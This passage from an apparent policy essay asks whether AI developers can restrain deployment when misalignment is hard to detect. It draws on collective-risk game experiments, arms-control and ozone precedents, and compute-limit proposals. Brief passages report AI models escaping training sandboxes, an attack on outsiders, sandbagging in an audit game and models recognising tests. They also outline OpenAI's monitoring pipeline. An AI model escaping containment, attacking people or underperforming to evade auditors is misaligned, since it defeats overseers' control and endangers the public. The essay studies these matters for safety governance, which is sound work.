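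The opposing case is that internal evidence could become convincing once a tool has a good enough record. Doctors act on blood tests without seeing the disease because researchers have checked the tests against patients whose condition they knew. Such a record is harder to build for AI because, as Smith and colleagues described, there are few confirmed cases of strategic deception to check a tool against.

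Internal evidence can also be useful when it isn't convincing by itself. The monitoring system OpenAI introduced after the attack starts with detectors that read a model's internal activity. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. This process can lead to a pause, because pausing a model under a 30-minute rule requires much less certainty than cancelling it.

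Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, drew a related distinction between legible and illegible problems in an essay later in 2025. Company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand legible problems, so they are unlikely to allow deployment until these appear to be solved. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may deploy a system before anyone has solved them. Dai concluded that solving legible problems can be worthless or even harmful, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai argued that researchers should work on illegible problems or make them more legible.

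OpenAI's October restart shows how this could happen. Sandbox escapes are easy to detect, and OpenAI stopped training because of them, then resumed once it had strengthened the sandbox. It is harder to tell whether the models would still attack outsiders if they found a way out, and the conditions for ending the second pause did not require an answer. Better containment is still valuable because it protects people from models whose alignment nobody can verify.

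Dai's argument assumes that leaders would hold a system back if a problem were perfectly clear. Critics doubt this, because competition and profit would push leaders to deploy it anyway. Carlsmith had made a similar point about warning shots. In 2025 and 2026, clear evidence did lead developers to stop training, withdraw an update and discard a snapshot, which counts against the strongest version of this criticism. These events are compatible with a weaker version, in which developers stop only long enough to make the visible problem go away. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and its most advanced training was running again less than three months after the attack ended.

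## Laboratory games about avoiding a shared disaster

Nobody can rerun OpenAI's summer of 2026 with better information to see whether the company would have stopped sooner, but economists can run similar tests on a small scale. They give groups of people real money, present them with a disaster they can avoid only by working together, and vary what the players know.

The usual design is the collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot. The group's target is €120, so a fair share is €2 per player per round. Players keep whatever they have not contributed if the pot reaches the target, but are likely to lose it if the pot falls short.

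*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used the same stakes, but a computer made the first three rounds of contributions. Groups that missed the target had a 50% chance of losing everything. Although everyone knew the target, only five of ten groups reached it when players were equally rich and could not communicate. The incentive to contribute was weak, since paying a fair share left each player with €20, while paying nothing after the first three rounds left €17 on average.

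### Unknown harm and an unknown threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) distinguished uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be from uncertainty about how much effort would prevent it. Four hundred students in Magdeburg played a one-round game in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of the game's four versions.

Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. In the other versions, a spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips) or both, after the players had contributed. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

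Suppose players know the threshold is 150, and the other nine contribute 135 chips in total. A player who contributes 14 chips instead of 15 saves €0.95, after subtracting the lost €0.05 return, but then loses €15 in the disaster. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, withholding one chip raises the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which costs the player €0.15 on average. Withholding it leaves the player €0.80 better off on average, and every player has the same incentive. The uncertainty turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. All ten would still do better if everyone contributed everything, leaving them with €10 each, than if no one contributed, when they would lose €4 each.

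Uncertainty about the loss does not create this temptation, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than the €6 a fair share costs. The results fit this reasoning well:

| What players did not know | Average proposal (chips) | Average group contribution (chips) | Players who gave less than they pledged | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 151.9 | 150.9 | 2% | 8 of 10 |
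| size of the loss | 149.1 | 155.5 | 2% | 10 of 10 |
| threshold | 166.3 | 77.2 | 82% | 0 of 10 |
| both | 167.0 | 79.9 | 75% | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, both failures happened because one player gave far less than promised. When it was unknown, 16 of the 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of success. The other four each had a 7% to 20% chance, and all of them failed when the wheel was spun.

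Every group succeeded when the loss was uncertain, but this does not show that doubts about danger are harmless. Every loss the wheel could land on was worth preventing, so the players never had to wonder whether there would be a disaster at all. The players in Tavoni and colleagues' game did have to wonder about this, and half of their groups failed. Developers who doubt that their systems are misaligned are closer to the situation of these players.

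### How much the uncertainty has to shrink

Withholding an expensive chip saves €0.95 and costs, on average, €15 divided by the width of the range of possible thresholds. By the same arithmetic, cooperation should return when the range is narrower than 15.8 chips, because withholding then costs more than it saves. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three narrower ranges to their earlier results.

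| Possible thresholds (chips) | Predicted game | Average group contribution (chips) | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | assurance game | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | assurance game | 153.5 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | prisoner's dilemma | 117.4 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | prisoner's dilemma | 112.9 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
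| 100–200 | prisoner's dilemma | 77.2 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

In the 145–155 version, the six groups that were not certain to avoid disaster each had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding it. In the 140–160 version, the best group contributed 139 chips, one short of having any chance.

Cooperation therefore broke down about where the theory predicted, but the players were less selfish than the theory assumes. It predicts no contributions once the range is wider than 15.8 chips, yet the 140–160 groups contributed 117 on average. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half, but still no group avoided the disaster. If AI development works similarly, better audits could make developers noticeably more careful without preventing a disaster.

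Information about a real danger usually arrives after people have started making decisions. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) studied this with the ten-round game. Players who knew that the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster on average, compared with 42% for players who knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Other groups started with the wide range and received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 did not help, and the chance of success was 38%. A warning that narrowed it to $108–132 clearly raised contributions in the second half and brought the chance of success to 61%, although with only ten groups the improvement in the chance of success was not statistically significant.

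After the narrow warning, groups contributed $124 on average, almost exactly the $125 that Hurlstone and colleagues' model predicts for self-interested players. Without a warning, the model predicts only $11, but groups contributed $101. Few groups contributed enough to be safe, even when doing so took only a little more money. Players who contributed $20 each had a 50% chance of disaster and would keep $11 on average. They would have kept $18 for certain by contributing $22 each, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much.

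### When players do not know the odds

Economists call uncertainty risk when the odds are known and ambiguity when they are not. A developer that cannot put a number on the chance of misalignment faces ambiguity. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) compared risk and ambiguity about the threshold in a ten-round game. Groups whose contributions fell short of the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money.

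Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was one of 13 amounts from €0 to €240, all equally likely. To create ambiguity, the researchers asked a student who did not know the purpose to divide 52 balls among the 13 amounts in any way. At the end of the game, someone drew one of the balls to set the threshold.

Groups contributed an average of €121 with a known threshold, €101 with known odds and €83 with unknown odds. Contributions varied most among groups with unknown odds, from €26 to €118. The fall from €121 to €101 was not really a failure of cooperation, because the best total for a group with known odds was €100. Beyond that, more safety would have cost more than it was worth. Self-interested players should have contributed €40 at most.

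The evidence that ambiguity does extra harm is weaker. Once the researchers controlled for each group's first proposals and first-round contributions, the gap between known and unknown odds shrank to about €11 and was not statistically significant. This adjustment may understate the harm if ambiguity works partly by making people start cautiously. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some other studies find that groups do better when they know the odds, while others find no significant difference.

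### A contrary result

*One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports a version of the poker-chip game played by 580 students in Vienna. When the researchers added up everyone's contributions, as in the earlier experiments, uncertainty about the threshold had no significant effect on contributions or success.

They suggest this may be because their players mostly kept their pledges. They had also left out the practice rounds, in which Barrett and Dannenberg's players could learn how others behaved. Another possible reason is that the expensive chips cost only €0.50. With a threshold between 100 and 200, this reduces the gain from withholding a chip to €0.30, down from €0.80. The theory still predicts failure, so the result counts against it, but the players had less reason to withhold chips.

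Carlsson and colleagues also tested a weakest-link rule, under which each player had to reach the threshold individually. Groups usually succeeded when they knew the threshold and almost always failed when they did not. This rule is closer to the two-developer model of AI than the rule that produced the contrary result, because one developer's caution can't make up for the other's deployment.

### Does communication help?

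All of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups could communicate, so their experiments do not show the effect of communication. Tavoni and colleagues compared groups with and without non-binding pledges. With pledges, the number of groups that reached the known target rose from five to seven out of ten when players were equally rich, and from two to six out of ten when they were unequally rich. Carlsson and colleagues found that pledges helped under both of their rules, especially the weakest-link rule.

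Pledges are less reliable when people have a reason to break them. In Barrett and Dannenberg's uncertain-threshold games, players proposed more than in the other versions and then gave about half as much. Many said afterwards that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication improved outcomes but did not affect genuine free riders.

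In Dannenberg and colleagues' ambiguous games, a group's first-round contributions predicted its later contributions (a correlation of 0.78) much better than its first proposals did (0.24, which was not statistically significant). This does not prove that early contributions cause later ones, because some groups may have had more generous members throughout. Still, 40% of players in these games said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known. A developer that wants its rivals to hold back would probably do better to pause visibly than to sign a statement in favour of pausing.

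Unlike players in most of these games, developers can also investigate the danger. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, let pairs of players buy private hints, correct 90% of the time, about whether the threshold was low or high. The players were trying to win a shared bonus rather than avoid a loss. Pairs succeeded 27% of the time without hints and 39% of the time when they could buy them. Success rose to 50% when each player could see whether the other had bought a hint, but not what it said. This suggests that telling rivals a developer has commissioned an audit could help, even if they cannot read the results. However, Stangenberg and Xu cite a study by Deb and colleagues of larger groups trying to avoid a disaster, in which the chance to acquire information made cooperation worse, partly because players did not update their beliefs enough.

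### How closely the games resemble AI development

When players know the threshold, each can see that their own choice may decide whether everyone suffers, much as a developer could if it knew which system was misaligned. When they don't know the threshold, their position is more like that of developers with many systems, any of which might be the dangerous one. Holding one system back is a certain loss and reduces the risk only slightly.

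The games may be too pessimistic in some respects. Only a few companies can build the most capable systems, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg deliberately used groups of ten, which strengthens the temptation to free-ride. Those companies also deal with one another repeatedly, and uncertainty did less damage in the ten-round games than in the one-round games.

The players also stood to lose only small sums. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a larger loss makes cooperation possible under greater uncertainty. If the loss were €100 instead of €15, the dividing line would move from 15.8 chips to 105, and even the 100–200 version would become an assurance game. This supports Shah's view that the prospect of extinction should make developers more careful than ordinary competitors. The students' failure to save €15 is therefore weak evidence of how executives would act if they believed everyone's life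 was at stake.

In other respects, the games are too optimistic. Players could trust the experimenters about the range of possible thresholds, but developers disagree about whether their systems are dangerous at all. The threshold also stayed fixed throughout each game, and Hurlstone and colleagues' warnings only narrowed the range. In AI, the threshold may differ from system to system, so what developers learn from one model may not apply to the next.

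In the 100–200 game, a group could avoid disaster without knowing the threshold by contributing all 200 chips, which is the game's equivalent of unconditional restraint. Only 29% of players proposed this, and no group contributed more than 107 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of the disaster is not enough when the threshold is uncertain, and that a treaty should add its own penalties, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions.

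## Past agreements made with and without good detection

Past agreements show how people behave when they stand to lose far more than €15. Governments and scientists have several times agreed not to do something they thought dangerous, sometimes with a reliable way to catch violators and sometimes with none. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer. In 1974 and 1975, biologists put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms.

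| Agreement | Had anyone established the danger? | Could others see a breach? | What restraint followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | partly; officials disputed the harm from fallout | yes, except for many underground tests | the superpowers moved their tests underground |
| Biological weapons | yes | no | the United States and Britain had already given theirs up; the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
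| Ozone | not fully | yes, from air samples | a planned cut of 50%, then a ban on most of the chemicals |
| DNA experiments | no | not easily | no known breaches during a pause of about seven months |

The nuclear test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention fit the idea that restraint depends on detection, but the Montreal Protocol and the pause on recombinant DNA research count against it.

### Nuclear tests above and below ground

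Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one crew member. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed people's health, though its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how public alarm pushed the governments towards a ban.

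In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a nuclear test ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The main difficulty was telling an underground explosion from an earthquake. New American data soon suggested that this was much harder than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data were misleading, but they complicated the talks for years. The negotiators therefore disagreed about how well the monitoring system would work as well as about how to use it.

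In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for inspectors to make 20 visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union. It later considered 8 to 10 visits enough, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. The Soviet Union usually offered 3, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and suggested 2 or 3 again at the end of 1962. According to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the United States eventually said it would accept 7, which the Soviet Union rejected.

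The American request implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If five of these were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 visits would have a 68% chance of reaching at least one test. Seven visits would have a 31% chance, and three would have a 14% chance. Inspectors who could pick out the most suspicious tremors would do better. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect system because it would still discourage cheating, but conservative senators insisted on an ironclad one.

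The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground, where countries could not observe each other's tests from afar. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that all sides agreed their existing systems could monitor the environments where tests were banned. Fallout then fell towards natural levels, while underground testing became routine.

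Detection was probably not the only reason for this. The tests that were easiest to see also produced the fallout that frightened the public, so banning them removed much of the political pressure. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to continue testing and made further tests one of their conditions for supporting the treaty, so even perfect detection might not have produced a complete ban. Detection also did not restrain countries outside the treaty. France and China went on testing in the atmosphere for years in full view.

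### A ban without inspectors

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both before countries signed the treaty in April 1972. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme only a few months before the signing, according to Leitenberg's testimony to a US congressional committee (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014).

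The Soviet programme grew to 40–50 facilities and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the plants were meant to start production if a major war seemed likely, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* reports that the organisation's staff were about evenly divided between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes, so an outsider who saw a laboratory growing dangerous bacteria would not have known whether the work was for weapons or for medicine.

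The treaty had been in force for more than 14 years when Vladimir Pasechnik (University of Maryland slides, 2013), the director of one of the main laboratories, defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British officials then knew about the programme and pressed Soviet leaders about it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, but they could not get the Soviet Union to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 under American pressure and promised to end it, but talks on opening the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. In 2014 three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

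In this case, violations were detected late, and detecting them achieved little even though officials complained repeatedly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. A country can therefore give up a weapon without being able to check whether its rivals have done the same, presumably if it thinks it can do without that weapon.

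A country that gives up a weapon may have trouble convincing others that it has. After the United States announced that it was ending its biological weapons programme, American agencies used a double agent to send Soviet intelligence false messages that the programme continued in secret. They stopped in 1971. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the messages did not cause the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet intelligence never found any such programme, but without inspections it had no straightforward way to confirm that none existed.

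### Why governments refuse inspections

States have seldom agreed to more inspections, even though that seems the obvious way to improve detection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter secret arming, but not so much that the monitoring state learns secrets it could use in a war or an arms race. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow.

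Ignoring a small discount for delay, the monitoring is good enough when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheater gains if it succeeds, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

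If λ is 10%, S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.1, monitoring has to catch at least 39% of attempts. If spies and satellites can catch that many alone, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the arming state cooperates with the monitoring. If raising τ to 39% would reveal too much, they make no deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They made no similar agreement on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production and only inspectors could have told the two apart. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how few war supplies it had.

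The dispute over test-ban inspections is another example. Khrushchev later wrote that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason to be suspicious, since American policymakers saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

Iraq shows what can happen when a state that has stopped arming can't safely prove it. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors wanted access to the office responsible for concealing the programmes, but that office also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had already infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons. They were inferring bad news from silence, as the economists do, but openness was so dangerous for Saddam that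 his silence proved very little.

Better inspection methods can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators later agreed on a narrower system, which included a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

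AI developers face a version of this problem. For example, Anthropic redacted much of METR's research assessment to avoid helping competitors. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. METR could play a similar role between developers, but the inspected developer might still worry, since the CIA used the inspection teams in Iraq to gather intelligence.

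### Limits on CFCs before the proof

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap and nontoxic, in refrigerators, insulation and electronics. Chemists had warned since 1974 that CFCs might destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. The same year, scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

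The evidence of ozone loss was serious but incomplete when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. In October 1986, NASA and other organisations had set up the Ozone Trends Panel, with more than 100 scientists, partly to find out whether the reported worldwide losses were real. Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* confirms that scientists were still debating the cause of the hole when the protocol was adopted. The chemical company DuPont told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Twenty-four countries still signed the first version, which required a 50% cut by 1999.

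Proof came soon after the signing. An Antarctic expedition had begun collecting data the month before, and Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988) reports that the expedition's detailed results left no doubt that human activity was responsible. Richard Benedick, who negotiated for the United States, dates the "smoking gun" to March 1988, six months after the signing. In June 1990, representatives of 93 countries agreed to ban production of most ozone-destroying chemicals, according to EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*.

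The treaty's design made this tightening easier. The parties set up expert panels and committed to reconsider the limits periodically in light of the panels' findings (The Foreign Service Journal, 2010). Governments therefore restricted more as the evidence improved, moving from research alone to a partial cut before they had proof, and then to a ban once they had it.

Substitutes also helped. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, which had a quarter of the CFC market, identified a leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. With a substitute, people could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, so the case for action depended less on scientific certainty.

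The two-developer model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a safe substitute provides 90% of the benefit of a risky system, so the gain from deploying the risky system alone falls from 1 to 0.1. At a risk of 8%, the substitute changes the developers' situation from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game in which each needs only 6% confidence that the other will hold back. In AI, the substitute might be a less capable system that does most of the same work.

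Evidence was still necessary even with a substitute. DuPont had one and still opposed drastic cuts in CFCs in 1987. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, in March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused three senators' request to stop making CFCs. DuPont reversed its position three weeks later, the same month the Ozone Trends Panel announced ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere.

Monitoring has worked well under the Montreal Protocol. Researchers on a Hawaiian volcano measured unexpectedly high levels of the banned gas CFC-11, and measurements from stations as far away as Greenland and Antarctica confirmed them, according to Popular Science's *The ozone hole is both an environmental success story and an enduring global threat*. The readings pointed to illegal production but did not immediately identify the producer.

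The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that governments can act before anyone proves a danger. It is weaker evidence that they can restrain dangerous products they cannot recognise. The treaty limited all CFCs, so nobody had to work out which batches were harmful, and a chemist could easily tell whether a factory was making them.

### The pause on DNA experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. The biochemist Paul Berg put off one line of his research because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

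In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to do the same. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), proposed postponing two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. For a third type, which put other animal DNA into bacteria, they advised only careful thought. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

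The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They had little new evidence that the work was safe, but they agreed that most experiments could go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out these terms. Laboratories with the strictest containment needed airlocks and filtered air. The scientists continued to defer a few kinds of work, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

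The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, some experiments required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that nobody had documented any harm to public health.

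The biologists, like OpenAI in 2026, restarted their work when they had better containment, without first establishing that what they were making was harmless. Their containment problem was easier than OpenAI's, because they could measure how well a weakened bacterium survived and did not have to worry that it would recognise the test.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that the pause was "universally observed". This is probably close to the truth, but he helped lead the effort and describes no system for checking laboratories. A secret violation might never have been discovered.

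Several things made agreement easier. The researchers who wanted to do the experiments raised the alarm themselves, and their laboratories would have been the first places at risk. They also preferred to write the rules before legislators did. The NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withhold money, a much simpler means of enforcement than any available to rival states. The pause was short and covered only part of the field.

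Berg doubts that the same approach would work for more recent controversies, which often involve economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreement. AI developers have much stronger commercial reasons to continue than those biologists did. The pause still shows that a whole research community can hold back because of a plausible worry, at least when it loses little by waiting.

### Detecting conduct and detecting a hidden property

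Each party to the four agreements could tell whether it was complying. A government knows whether it has exploded a bomb, and a biologist knows whether an experiment uses DNA from an animal virus. The problem was whether anyone else could find out. A ban on misaligned AI would have that problem too, and developers might also be unable to tell whether their own AI is misaligned.

Coe and Vaynman write that "arming is not inherently hard to observe", because a state can always open its territory to inspectors. In their model, states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed no other secrets, however strong the temptation to cheat. That conclusion doesn't hold for misalignment. In the numerical example, monitoring had to catch 39% of attempts. Arms inspectors can reach any detection rate they need if they have enough access, but an auditor with complete access to a model can catch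 only what current methods reveal.

Deterrence also works differently for AI than for missiles. The threat of punishment deters a state from secretly building missiles because the state has to decide to build them, but a developer may release a misaligned system without knowing it. With a 20% prior risk of misalignment, even if developers honestly released only systems that passed the earlier 70% test, about 7% of those systems would still violate a ban on misaligned AI. Punishing these violations might encourage more careful testing, but without a duty to test, it might also lead developers to avoid checking for misalignment.

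False alarms would also be a problem. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss secret arming but never flags a state that has complied. They think a modest number of false alarms would not change their conclusions, but acknowledge that more would make a deal harder to sustain, since a state might be punished even if it complied. In the sandbagging game, auditors initially suspected all three benign models, and few developers would sign a treaty that relied on a test with so many false alarms.

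The DNA pause is a closer precedent for an AI agreement than the nuclear test ban. An unidentified tremor, like a suspicious transcript, could have an innocent explanation. But the Soviet government knew whether a tremor was a bomb, and a visit to the site might have settled the matter for everyone else. The biologists did not know whether their creations would be dangerous, so they restricted types of experiment they could recognise in advance. An AI agreement could similarly restrict something easier to observe than alignment, such as computing power.

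### How representative are these cases?

These four cases are famous, and useful here partly because they support different conclusions. They can't show how often restraint fails when detection is poor. The sample also leaves out agreements that nobody tried to negotiate. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that verification matters but starts with the more basic question of why adversaries negotiate at all.

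Coe and Vaynman did better by including negotiations that failed. They chose settings that differed in period, weapons and type of state, and the arms races there account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they still had to judge from historical records whether officials saw the trade-off as severe or mild, already knowing how each negotiation had ended.

Undiscovered violations also tend to make agreements with poor detection look more successful than they are. If Pasechnik had not defected in 1989, people might have believed for several more years that the Biological Weapons Convention was working without verification. Inspectors in Iraq likewise learned about parts of its weapons programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in a family dispute. Poor detection may also be part of why the DNA pause has a clean record.

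The cases also differ in many ways besides detection. In the two cases where people held back before anyone had proved the danger, they gave up relatively little. CFC producers had substitutes on the way, and the biologists lost a few months. Neither case is strong evidence about whether AI developers would give up a large commercial or military advantage because of an unproven risk.

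## Agreements that do not require detecting misalignment

AI developers could agree to restrict something they can recognise in advance, as biologists did when they postponed some DNA experiments in 1974. For example, they could set a limit on something measurable, such as computing power, and hold back every system above it, whether or not anyone had found that system to be misaligned. Developers can therefore agree to hold back without being able to detect misalignment. But deciding where to set the limit and when to lift it may still require evidence about alignment.

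| Agreement | What someone has to measure | Who could check | Where alignment evidence may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing power | the number of AI chips and what they are doing | international inspectors | setting and lifting the limit |
| Limit on capability | a score, such as how well a model predicts text | evaluators inside the company | deciding when developers may pass the limit |
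| Fixed delay | when training ended and how staff use the new model | evaluators inside the company | deciding what happens when the delay ends |
| No use until cleared | the strength of the developer's safety argument | a regulator or licensed tester | the safety argument itself |

### Limits on computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips without knowing anything about a model's aims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways governments could check one another's compliance. In the simplest, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start this immediately if they allowed the visits.

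A less intrusive method would locate each chip by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. With either method, Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a secret data centre may be hard to find.

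Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could re-run some of that work in another data centre that both sides trust. An agreement could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, produces about 200 gigabytes of uncompressed updates at every training step, while a page of text sent to a user takes only a few kilobytes. A slow connection would therefore let a group of chips answer users' questions but make it very inefficient for several groups to train a large model together.

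Scher and Thiergart think it is hard to verify that nobody is doing a large training run, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one run across many sites. Suppose a treaty bans runs of more than 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A site with 5,000 chips would need 19 months to reach the limit, but ten such sites working together would need less than two. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

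Most of the methods in the survey need years of research before anyone can use them. More physical access can often make up for missing technology, but governments have resisted granting it in arms control. Counting chips reveals less than inspecting a company's code, so it should be easier to negotiate than most inspections of AI. Re-running a company's work would reveal much more than counting its chips.

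In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a treaty that would limit computing power as part of a general halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track chips. It would also ban research that makes the treaty harder to verify or helps bring about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

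The ban on research exists because a cap on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing power needed to get the same result falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a training run at the cap would produce a model as good as one that takes nine times as much computing power today. For the cap to stay effective, either it has to keep falling or developers have to stop improving their algorithms. Inspectors would find research on algorithms much harder to monitor than chips.

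None of this requires anyone to examine a model's aims. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might depend on evidence that each system is safe, but they think the science is too undeveloped for that, so they use the computing power used in training as a proxy for danger. They also consider how one country could test another's models. Secure hardware could show that the tested model is the one the developer uses, which would prevent a rival from submitting a harmless substitute, but it would not make the test better at revealing misalignment.

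### Limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed limiting what models can do instead of how much computing power goes into them. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed in November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman's case for a limit doesn't depend on finding a misaligned system, because they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

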